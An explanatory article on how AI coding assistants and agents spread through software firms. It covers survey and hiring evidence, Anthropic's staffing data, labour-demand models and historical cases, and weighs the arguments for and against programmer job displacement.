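# AI coding tools inside firms: adoption, worker resistance and the effect on programming jobs

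## How software teams work and how AI tools reach them

AI coding tools use large language models to write, explain, test and correct computer code. Programmers took them up widely from 2022, when the tools could finish a line or a function that a person had begun. The tools of 2026 can turn a written request into a complete code change for colleagues to check. Software firms have bought them quickly, many now require their engineers to use them, and some engineers object. People also disagree about what the tools will do to jobs. Some expect displacement, in which machines do the work and firms want less human labour. Others think that cheaper software will create enough new work to keep programmers employed, or that the number of jobs matters less than who controls the tools and who takes the gains.

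Much of this dispute turns on which parts of software work the tools actually do. Typing code is only one part.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose customers of a payroll product ask for a button that downloads a year of payslips at once. Someone on the team, often a product manager, writes up the request as an issue, which is an entry in a shared task list. The engineers use the issue to discuss what the button should do and which existing code it affects. Once they agree, one of them builds the button on a branch, a separate copy of the code, so that unfinished work doesn't disrupt anyone else's. The developer regularly saves the work as commits, which are small changes that each have a short description and can be reversed later. When the button works, the developer submits a pull request, which is a request for colleagues to check the commits before they are added to the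 main code.

The colleagues then do a code review, in which they read the changes, ask for alterations and eventually merge the result. The last step is the release, a numbered version of the software that users can get. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) describe this sequence on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where many firms store code and review changes to it.

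Large firms add their own checks. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) lists automated tests that show whether new code works with the old, a scan for security holes, and formal approval before release. Firms also limit which employees may change a live system, and they log every change.

Researchers measure at different points along this route, which matters when comparing their results. Commits and pull requests measure activity, while releases are closer to what users receive. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) counts resolved issues, which close once the work is running in the live product, and resolved "epics", which are whole projects or features. An engineer could double their commits without resolving more issues or epics.

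### Three generations of tools

AI coding assistants suggest code or answer questions while a developer works in the editor. GitHub launched Copilot, the first to reach a wide public, in June 2022. It used the code and comments around the cursor to suggest what came next, and the developer could accept or ignore the suggestion. In September 2023 Copilot and a rival editor, Cursor, added a chat window where developers could ask what an unfamiliar piece of code did or why it was failing.

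A coding agent carries out a multi-step programming task itself. The agents that arrived in early 2025 work beside the developer. They take a written instruction, search the code, edit several files, run tests and try again when the tests fail, while the developer watches and approves the edits. Unattended agents followed within months. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced one that a developer can assign to an issue as they would a colleague. It runs on a cloud machine, where it finds and changes the relevant code, runs tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. It then notifies the developer, who reviews the draft. For the payslip button, autocomplete would have saved some typing, but an unattended agent could have drafted the whole change.

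Demirer and colleagues classify the tools by what they do at each step:

| Step | Autocomplete | Agent beside the developer | Unattended agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing lines of code | Speeds up the developer | Writes, developer approves | Writes on its own |
| Editing whole files | No role | Writes, developer approves | Writes on its own |
| Making commits | No role | Helps the developer | Makes them |
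| Preparing pull requests | No role | Helps the developer | Opens them for human review |
| Assembling a project | No role | No role | No role |
| Releasing it | No role | No role | No role |

The two agent columns have started to merge. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, depending on the task's size and how closely the developer supervises. The bottom two rows are also simplified, since an agent can technically publish a release, but they fit what developers report. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those developing with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

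People also oversee the earlier steps. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who work with agents, in which 63% required approval or a warning before an agent took a risky action and 53% restricted what it could access. Half wanted additional human review for high-risk changes, and 38% relied on automated tests. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the most common answer to a question about trust, given by 48%, was that respondents trust AI output when they can easily verify it.

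The work this supervision involves varies. *WhatsCode* (2025) covers 25 months of AI-generated code changes at the messaging service WhatsApp, in areas with compliance requirements. Engineers rolled out the change with one click in 60% of cases and took it over and revised it in the other 40%.

### How a large firm buys a tool

A freelance programmer can subscribe to a coding tool in minutes, but an engineer at a bank usually can't, because large companies block unapproved software on work computers. Coding tools handle proprietary code and sometimes customer data, so legal, security and purchasing staff first have to check that the vendor protects this material and negotiate terms and a price.

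*Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025), a privacy comparison of coding assistants, gives an idea of what these staff look for. The vendor should keep no copy of what engineers type or the tool returns, promise by contract not to train models on the firm's data, and hold an independent security certification. Enterprise subscriptions often include such protections, which consumer ones often lack. Chen and Stratton write that firms typically also run a small pilot, and that the length of the whole process varies widely between firms.

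Some of that difference comes from the timing of contract reviews. A manager who wants a tool outside the regular purchasing cycle has to write a business case, wait for legal and security reviews, find the money and get all the decision-makers into a meeting. A scheduled contract review brings the same people together anyway. Raymond and Dillon show that purchases cluster around these reviews even for GitHub's ordinary code-storage product. Before Copilot existed, the share of firms adding licences rose from roughly 10% to 40% in the two months around a review. They later use the review dates as a natural experiment on hiring. Once a firm adopts Copilot, it generally buys licences for most of its technical staff.

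Even a firm eager to use AI coding tools may not increase its use as soon as new models come out. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one business-software company that supplied Cursor and then Claude Code with no cap on users or on tokens, the small units of text by which vendors meter use. Anthropic released three notable models between September 2025 and February 2026, but use inside the company rose later than each release, in step with the company's own rollout. This is only one, unusually enthusiastic firm, but I expect slower buyers to lag further, so the date a capability appears is a poor guide to when it could affect a firm's output or hiring.

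### How far the tools have spread

Raymond and Dillon tracked Copilot licences at 5,414 firms in the Americas and Europe, all of them existing GitHub customers. The enterprise version went on sale in January 2023. Adoption, which they define as holding at least one licence, rose gradually to 62% of the firms by mid-2025. The firms are large and established, averaging 8,284 workers and together employing 38% of the US programming workforce, so the figure is weak evidence about start-ups.

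Individual use outpaced company purchasing. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reported that 90% of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in a Google survey used AI. This figure is compatible with the number of firms that hold a licence for a single product, because it counts people who use any AI.

Agents have spread faster than Copilot did. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) has the highest recent figure. It found that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains, which sells programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 developers and weighted the answers to represent the world's developer population. Stack Overflow's figures are lower. In its October 2026 results, 66% of AI users used coding agents, and its *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 37% of respondents used agents daily at work in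 April 2026, up from 14% in the 2025 survey.

Differences in who answered the surveys explain only a little of the gap. The April survey included students and academics, but even among its developers, just 40% used agents daily. Some of the rest may come from a few months of growth and from differences in what people count as an agent. It seems safe to conclude that most professional programmers were using agents weekly in mid-2026, but the share using them daily is much less certain.

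Developers can use an agent every week without handing it most of their work. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated that agents wrote about 47% of their previous month's code outright, and that they wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. These shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from percentage ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Only about 22% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code.

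The leading products have also changed. By mid-2026, 39% of developers used Claude Code at work, while Copilot's share had fallen to 21% from 29% a year earlier. Raymond and Dillon's employment data end in June 2025, so their hiring results mostly concern a tool that completed code and answered questions.

### Tasks, jobs and the demand for labour

A job includes many tasks. To measure how much of each technical job overlaps with what Copilot does, Raymond and Dillon collected LinkedIn descriptions of positions that began between 2018 and 2022 and had an AI model score them. The score, called code intensity, is the share of a job's described duties that consists of writing, testing, documenting, explaining and debugging code. Software engineers scored highest at 47%, followed by application developers at 36% and data engineers at 33%. Infrastructure engineers scored 19% and systems engineers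 7%. LinkedIn profiles show what people choose to say about their work, not how they spend their hours, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. Still, a tool that is excellent at coding tasks does not cover a large part of even a software engineer's job.

What that does to employment depends on more than the tool. Raymond and Dillon set out the possibilities in an accounting identity, which holds for any group of jobs in a firm, such as junior software engineers:

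L = mT/a

L is the labour the firm needs from the group. T is the total software work the firm takes on, m is the share of that work that goes to the group, and a is productivity, the number of tasks the group completes per unit of labour. AI can change T, m and a.

Productivity works through a. If a rises and nothing else changes, the firm needs fewer people. But a can fall if engineers spend more time checking and repairing AI-written code than they save by not writing it. Scale works through T, because cheaper software may lead a firm to build things it would previously have skipped, which raises its need for labour in every group. Reallocation works through m. A senior engineer might use an agent for work they once gave to a junior, or developers might take on testing that a separate team used to do.

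An example with some invented numbers shows how these combine, and how a modest overall fall in the need for labour can hide a large one for juniors. If the 47% is a share of working time, and a tool doubles the speed of coding but changes nothing else, work that took 100 hours now takes 76.5. So a rises by about 31%, and the firm needs 23.5% less labour for the same output. If lower costs also lead the firm to take on 20% more work, the fall in labour shrinks to about 8%. If the juniors' share of the work then drops from 30% to 24%, with seniors picking up the difference, the firm's total need for labour still falls by 8%, but its need for juniors falls by 27% while its need for seniors hardly changes.

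The identity gives the amount of labour a firm wants, but not how the firm gets there. It can lay people off or hire fewer replacements as people leave. The average firm in Raymond and Dillon's sample employs 823 technical workers and hires about 18 a month, or roughly 212 a year. If a firm of that size normally hired just enough people to replace those who left, it could shrink its technical staff by 8% within a year by cutting hiring by about a third, provided people kept leaving at the usual pace. The change would not appear in layoffs, because nobody would be laid off, or in total separations, which include resignations, because departures would continue as usual. It would appear only in hiring and, more slowly, in headcount.

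Outside researchers rarely observe m, T or a. Raymond and Dillon observe only employment and hiring, so their estimate for any one group combines all three effects. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm removes T, which is common to both, and leaves differences in reallocation and productivity. Expectations are harder to remove, because managers hire for the work they think is coming. A manager who believes that agents will soon do much of that work may stop recruiting before productivity has risen.

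## The case that the tools displace programmers

People who expect displacement think AI coding tools will raise engineers' productivity faster than firms find extra software worth building, so firms will want less engineering labour. Most of them also expect junior engineers to lose the most, because agents are best at the kind of work that seniors delegate.

AI company leaders have made the boldest forecasts. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10–20% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Co-founder Jack Clark says the company's experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and that Claude now does much of that work. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers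 anymore thanks to AI* quotes him as saying Anthropic hires more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Some economists also see early signs of displacement. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) links falling employment among young workers to occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it.

These claims vary widely in scope. A firm could want fewer junior programmers without the occupation shrinking, and the occupation could shrink without unemployment rising, if programmers found other work. Amodei's forecast would come true only if AI affected most office work the way it affects programming. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's own head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that there was no significant effect on the US labour market so far. That doesn't rule out a forecast that runs to 2030, but for now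 the evidence has to come from narrower parts of the labour market, and programming is the obvious one to check.

### Why firms might want fewer engineers, and fewer juniors especially

In an example with hypothetical numbers, a firm has 30 junior and 70 senior engineers. A coding agent makes them all 25% more productive, and the firm takes on 10% more software work in response. It now needs 1.10/1.25 = 0.88 times as much labour as before, a fall of 12%.

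Suppose seniors also give some of the juniors' work to agents, so the juniors' share of the work drops from 30% to 25%. The firm then needs about 27% fewer juniors (0.88 × 25/30 = 0.73) and about 6% fewer seniors (0.88 × 75/70 = 0.94). That leaves 22 juniors and 66 seniors.

The firm would need 25% more work to keep all 100 positions, but 50% more to keep 30 juniors. If its work grew by 40%, it would need more than 100 engineers in total but fewer than 30 juniors.

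The juniors' share drops in the example because a senior engineer who delegates a task has to describe it, answer questions and check the result, which takes about as much effort with an agent as with a junior, and the agent usually finishes sooner and costs less. This only works for tasks that someone can specify well in advance, such as adding a field to a form or fixing a bug with a known cause. Teams tend to give those tasks to people who are still learning the code. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) interprets Anthropic's hiring as a sign that managers think agents can replace juniors on well-defined tasks but don't yet trust agents with a senior's judgment or autonomy.

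According to this argument, agents have taken much of the work that junior programmers did, and a faster junior is worth hiring only if enough of that work is left. Firms may therefore not want more juniors even though, as Raymond and Dillon note, novices gain the most from AI in experiments.

Managers' expectations about AI also discourage junior hiring more than senior hiring. A new graduate often takes up much of seniors' time at first, and the firm hires them partly for the work they will do in three or four years, which agents may be doing by then. Hochstein points out that an industry that stops hiring juniors eventually runs out of seniors. But a single firm has little incentive to prevent this shortage, since competitors can hire away the people it trains.

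Firms can also keep their juniors and change what they do. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to extract the tasks in about 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and classify them by whether generative AI could greatly speed them up. From the third quarter of 2023, advertised work shifted away from tasks that it could. Changes in the mix of jobs that firms advertised accounted for 52% of the shift, and changes to the content of jobs they continued to advertise accounted for 39.5%. Both changes contributed to the shift among junior postings. The data cover all occupations, and job adverts are only a rough guide to the work, but the result weakens the assumption that juniors whose old tasks disappear have nothing else to do.

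### How much more agents may soon do

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This matters for displacement because junior programmers are normally assigned a day's work at a time, not single lines of code.

METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the horizon for coding was doubling about every four months. If that continued, a one-day horizon would become a working week in about nine months and a working month in about a year and a half. A 50% success rate is too low to leave an agent unsupervised, so these dates are a better guide to which tasks firms could start delegating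 than to when they could stop having a person check the work.

Coding makes up less than half of even a software engineer's described duties, which might limit displacement, but people who expect displacement can reply that the tools also help with much of the rest. Anthropic cites an estimate that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations. Speeding up a task doesn't mean taking it over, though, and actual use covers a much smaller share of tasks.

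The AI Futures Project has tried to forecast when full automation will arrive. Its milestone for programming is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates for this milestone of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). The forecasters were very uncertain, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070 or never.

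Their simplest model starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. It assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, t is the time from now, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. At those values, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

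The starting value is quite uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. But starting from an uplift of 1.2 today delays the model's date by only one year, to May 2029, while doubling every ten months instead of every five delays it by almost two years. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether the recent trend continues, and much of the evidence for that trend comes from surveys of people who work at an AI company.

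In November the group shortened its forecasts sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August models had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

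If that second forecast is right, the argument about juniors covers only a small part of the change. The Automated Coder milestone has weaker implications for jobs, because it is defined by a choice between engineers and AI that no company has to make. A company could value its agents more than its engineers and still keep the engineers, because the two together produce more than the agents alone. Even AI that could do all the work would face the purchasing and rollout delays that slow today's tools.

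### What has happened at Anthropic

AI laboratories are the most advanced users of their own tools, so their staffing may be an early sign of what other firms will do. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents working under employees' direction logged six times as many hours as the employees. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that engineers' commits rose fivefold in six months. An employee in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week. At that volume, AI almost certainly writes most of the company's code.

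The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that in an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The change was especially abrupt for performance engineers, who make software run faster. One interviewee said AI had "basically overnight changed what we were looking for".

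But Anthropic also tripled in size in a year, and its technical workforce kept growing. Technical teams fell only from 61% to 56% of all staff, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026). Anthropic attributes that fall partly to the normal growth of business functions and partly to non-technical staff using coding tools to build software themselves. If these figures cover about the same period, technical staff grew to roughly 2.75 times their earlier number, and the number of juniors would have risen by about 80% despite their smaller share.

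Anthropic, the most advanced adopter, has so far added engineers, probably including junior ones. But its growth may be hiding displacement. Few firms triple in a year, and a firm that made the same change in its mix of junior and senior staff while keeping its technical workforce constant would employ a third fewer juniors.

It is less clear that AI caused the whole change in the hiring mix. A company that has become rich and famous can attract senior people it couldn't before, and there is no similar company without agents to compare it with. The manager survey is better evidence of cause than the hiring shares, but most managers did not report hiring fewer people because of AI. Anthropic also sells the agents. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing ahead of the company's expected stock market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic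 Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026).

In the cases Anthropic has described, existing staff have mostly moved to other work rather than left. One product design team wrote short pieces of text for the company's website until Claude took that over in spring 2026. The team then switched to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Such moves are much easier in a company growing this fast.

### Who lost from earlier automation

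Past automation has hurt different groups of workers, and in the Netherlands it hurt people already in the job. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, studied private firms outside finance around the time of large automation investments. They found that automation made existing workers more likely to leave. Over five years, these workers lost an estimated 9% of one year's earnings, mostly because they worked fewer days. The losses were larger for older workers and at smaller firms. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), in *Firm-Level Automation*, found that automating firms grew faster than others overall, but that their job growth slowed markedly around the time of the investment.

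When German firms installed robots, young people entering the labour market bore more of the burden. Raymond and Dillon consider this the closer match to Copilot, because the adopting firms hired fewer people but had no increase in departures.

Telephone operators are the clearest case of an occupation that automation nearly eliminated. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T introduced mechanical switching in over half of the US telephone network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared cities that switched at different times. Most operator jobs disappeared, but later cohorts of young women were as likely to be employed as before, because clerical and service work grew. Existing operators, however, were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work a decade later.

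These cases support the claim that automation can sharply reduce the labour a firm wants for particular work, but they give much less support to Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment. They also differ on whether the losses fall on newcomers or existing workers. The Dutch study found that investments in computers caused no losses like those from automation, which counts against the displacement view. An AI coding assistant looks a lot like a better computer program for engineers, but an unattended agent that takes a whole assignment looks more like automation, so evidence from the older tools may understate what agents will do.

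### What the displacement view predicts

For software jobs, the view makes several predictions that evidence could contradict:

- Firms that adopt the tools should hire fewer programmers than similar firms that have not yet adopted them. If both cut hiring equally, something else is probably responsible, such as interest rates or a weak market for software.
- The fall should be largest for juniors in jobs with high code intensity. A similar fall for junior accountants would count against the explanation.
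- Productivity should rise by more than the amount of software work firms take on. If engineers are no faster, firms may be cutting jobs on expectations alone, and those cuts could reverse.
- Agents should have a larger effect than autocomplete, and the effect should reach senior engineers as agents learn to handle vaguer assignments.
- Total programming employment should end up lower than it would have been without AI. If smaller firms or other industries hire the people whom large adopters turn away, the jobs have moved.

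Layoffs are missing from this list because firms can shrink without them, so a low layoff count is weak evidence against the view.

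## The case that software work resists displacement

Critics of the displacement view think that writing code was never the main obstacle to producing software, and that people will want far more software as it gets cheaper. Neither would be enough on its own to preserve jobs. Most jobs could still disappear if people remain necessary but one engineer can do the work of five. However much demand grows, firms have no reason to hire anyone if machines do all the work.

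### Deciding, executing and delivering

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software work into three layers. Deciding means framing the problem, specifying what the software should do and planning the work. Executing means designing the software and writing the code. Delivering means testing the software, integrating it with existing systems, maintaining it and taking responsibility for the result. Engineers move back and forth between the layers. A button for downloading payslips, for example, requires someone to decide whether former employees can use it and to make sure that nobody can download a colleague's payslips.

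The two Princeton computer scientists argue that AI has compressed the middle layer and left the others largely unchanged. They cite Demirer and colleagues' finding that agents increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases. They also cite a 2019 paper reporting that earlier studies' estimates of the share of developers' time spent coding ranged from 9% to 61%.

That range is too wide to show how much labour AI could save. If coding became instant, an engineer who spends 9% of their time on it would get about 10% more done, while one who spends 61% would get about 156% more done. In the second case, a firm with no extra work would need 61% less labour. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of this saving has already happened, so even perfect coding agents would change little from here. But firms may not have adjusted their staffing yet.

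Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep deciding what to build, because a good specification depends on what users need, what the market wants, what the organisation's priorities are and sometimes what regulators require. Teams that rush the specification run into problems later. AI will make more of these decisions as it improves. But once every firm can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. Software also keeps getting more complex, so Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the harder decisions to run out.

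People who argue that software work resists displacement find support in *No Silver Bullet*, a 1986 essay by the software engineer Fred Brooks. He separated the accidental difficulties of programming, such as clumsy languages, from the essential difficulty of working out exactly what a program should do. Better tools remove only the accidental difficulties, so Brooks expected no single tool, including AI, to make programmers ten times as productive.

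This explains why firms would keep paying for good decisions, but they might need only a few senior engineers to make them.

Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why delivering software still needs people, and only the first depends on today's technology. AI is currently too unreliable for teams to release important code that nobody has fully tested and understood. In logs from open-source developers who volunteered to share them, only 44% of agent-written code ended up in commits. But even if AI became reliable, professional norms, liability law and regulation could still require people to answer for software. Engineers who decide what to build and answer for the result also need a deep understanding of the code and the business, which takes time to acquire even when an agent writes the code.

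Only the accountability argument would still hold if models became much better, and it depends on rules that governments and firms could relax. It also gives little indication of how many engineers firms would need. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the lifting, but one crane operator does work that once required many labourers.

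### Why cheaper software could mean more engineers

The number of jobs therefore depends on how much more software people want when its price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses a simple model of an industry:

p = w/A

L = D(p)/A

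Here p is the price, w is the wage, A is output per worker, D(p) is the amount customers buy at that price, and L is the labour the industry needs. The equation resembles the earlier identity, L = mT/a, with a single group of workers and the price determining the total amount of work. A rise in A cuts the labour needed for each unit of output, but it also cuts the price, which increases sales. If the elasticity ε is constant, L is proportional to A^(ε − 1), so a rise in A increases labour when ε is above 1 and reduces it when ε is below 1.

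Suppose the cost of producing software falls by 20% and the price falls by the same amount. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers buy about 40% more software (0.8^−1.5 = 1.40). Each unit needs 20% less labour, so total labour rises by about 12% (1.40 × 0.8 = 1.12). If the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy about 12% more and total labour falls by about 11%.

The outcome changes if firms keep some of the saving as profit:

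| Elasticity | Change in labour if the price falls by 20% | Change in labour if the price falls by 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −11% | −16% |
| 1.0 | 0% | −11% |
| 1.5 | +12% | −6% |

When only half the saving reaches the price, the elasticity of demand has to exceed about 2.1 before employment rises. The threshold is the same in a fully competitive market if engineers' pay makes up only half the price of software and the rest covers costs such as sales, servers and customer support. The elasticity must therefore exceed 1 at a minimum, and it may have to be much higher for software firms with high profit margins.

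Narayanan and Kapoor believe that demand for software is highly elastic, but they give examples instead of an estimate. Modern cars run on about a hundred million lines of code, and people now use AI to build small one-off tools that weren't worth making before. They contrast software with food, where mechanisation sharply reduced the number of farm jobs because people can only eat so much.

Recent US figures are consistent with strong demand. *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) counts a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% over the previous two decades, while total software output grew by about 9.3% a year after adjusting for price changes.

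These figures show that productivity and employment can rise together, but not that lower prices caused the extra demand. Bessen calculates productivity by dividing output by the number of developers, so output always grows faster than productivity when employment rises, whatever the reason. Firms may have bought more software because they were moving to cloud services or investing in AI, and might have done so even at the old price.

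Employment can also reach a record while being lower than it would have been without AI. In *AI and Coder Employment*, the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) track a wider group of programming-intensive jobs, including web developers and database administrators. Employment in this group grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by only about 1% a year afterwards. Part of the slowdown came from weaker growth in the industries that employ these workers, but after allowing for that, Crane and Soto still find growth about 3 percentage points a year lower. They can't be sure that AI was responsible, but this is roughly what the displacement view predicts. They also think demand is more likely to respond strongly in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products.

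### What earlier labour-saving tools did

Programmers have been automating parts of their own work since the 1950s. Compilers let them write in more readable languages, such as FORTRAN and COBOL, by translating the code into machine instructions. Packaged software let a firm buy a payroll program instead of writing one. Both reduced the programming needed for a given result, yet the number of US programmers grew from almost none around 1950 to 176,000 in 1970, according to *Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

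Critchlow and colleagues also forecast that the number of programmers would reach 250,000 in 1980, with easier languages and a wider range of packaged programs moderating demand. *Enumerating full-time programmers*, which put the 1973 total at 180,000, questioned whether the jobs available justified the many courses that trained programmers. According to Fortune (2025), the US had more than 300,000 programmers in 1980. The figures for 1970 and 1980 come from different surveys, so the size of the forecasting error is uncertain, but the new tools didn't stop the occupation from growing quickly.

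Longer series show a split after 2000. *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen 2016) gives Census Bureau counts of everyone in computer occupations, from programmers to support staff. The narrower counts below combine several sources, so only large changes in them are reliable.

| Year | All computer occupations | People classed as computer programmers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | 450,000 | 176,000 |
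| 1980 | 781,000 | Over 300,000 |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | No comparable figure |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | Over 700,000 at the peak in the early 2000s |
| 2010 | 4.0 million | No comparable figure |
| 2014 | 4.6 million | About 440,000 |
| 2025 | No comparable figure | About half the peak |

US computer employment more than doubled in the 1990s but grew by only 18% in the 2000s. Beckhusen attributes the slowdown to the dot-com collapse. Offshoring may also have contributed, because firms were moving programming work to lower-paid countries in those years. National totals can't separate the two causes, but they do show that offshoring did not shrink computer employment overall.

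The fall in the number of "computer programmers" is weaker evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor than it looks, because some of it was relabelling. In official statistics, programmers mostly write code to other people's specifications, while software developers also work out what users need and design the product. The decline in programmers and growth in developers therefore looks like a shift from jobs that mainly involve executing to jobs that also involve deciding and delivering. But *How many programmers are there?* notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its categories in 1983 and 2000, and attributes part of the later decline to people moving into new categories. Crane and Soto also find that people who call themselves software developers do a lot of hands-on coding, so the two titles are a poor guide to who decides and who executes.

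According to Bessen, output per developer rose by 150% from 2003 to 2025, as cloud computing and automated testing spread. The number of developers also rose, as it had with the early tools.

The main weakness of this history as evidence about AI is that computers were getting cheaper at the same time. Annual sales of personal computers rose from about 40,000 in 1976 to nearly 20 million in 1990, and all those machines needed software. Programming jobs would probably have multiplied even if programming had never become easier. So the record shows that labour-saving tools don't have to shrink the occupation, but we can't tell from it how much extra software people buy purely because it costs less to write.

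Official projections mostly extend this history. In *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of software developers will grow by 10% from 2025 to 2035, starting from 1.72 million by its count. Its projection for 2024–34 was 15.8% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Both projections assume that technology advances at its historical pace, and the bureau warns in *Employment Projections* (2026) that its method is unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. The projections therefore do little to settle whether AI breaks the historical pattern.

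### Objections

AI has already started to take on the work around writing code. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes how the team behind Anthropic's Claude Code uses AI for first-pass code review and test generation, while human experts check security-sensitive code and anything with legal risk. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that developers can use AI to draft user stories, which are short descriptions of how a feature will help its users and are often the first step in a specification.

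Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people have kept the most important parts of the work. Checking code has become one of the Claude Code team's main bottlenecks. But if AI became better than engineers at checking software, requiring an engineer to repeat the check would add cost and little safety. Banks and hospitals might keep the requirement, because they are regulated and their mistakes are expensive, while game companies might drop it. If AI could do all white-collar work, which Lifland and colleagues think may happen before 2028, the number of engineers would depend almost entirely on such requirements. As Bessen points out, demand has no effect on employment once machines replace people completely.

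Demand can also stop growing much when prices fall. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth in the US was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. When cloth was expensive, many people went without it for most purposes, so lower prices attracted many new buyers and led to new uses. During the nineteenth century, output per cotton worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Eventually people had all the cloth they wanted, and further productivity gains cut jobs.

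Nobody knows how far along this path software is. Demand for cotton took more than a century to exhaust, but a technology that cuts prices faster would exhaust demand sooner. Some consumer software may already be close to the limit. A footnote to *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* mentions evidence that AI led to more mobile apps without any increase in app use, because people's attention is limited. Business software probably has more room to grow, since many office processes are still manual.

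The objection that seems hardest to answer is that spending on software could rise without creating jobs for engineers. In Bessen's model, wages are the only cost, so employment rises whenever customers spend more. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5 and prices fall by 20%, customers spend about 12% more. But if 15% of that spending now goes to AI vendors, 5% less is left for wages than before (1.12 × 0.85 = 0.95). At unchanged pay, the industry would employ 5% fewer engineers while selling 40% more software.

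People in other occupations may also build much of the new software themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect otherwise. They argue that people had similar hopes for FORTRAN, COBOL and the database language SQL, and were wrong each time, because making good decisions and taking responsibility for them was harder than learning the syntax. This argument is convincing for a bank's payment system but much less so for the one-off tools they cite as a sign of growing demand, since someone who builds a small tool for their own use already knows what it should do and bears the consequences if it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that today's software engineers may not fill the new roles.

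### What would count against this view

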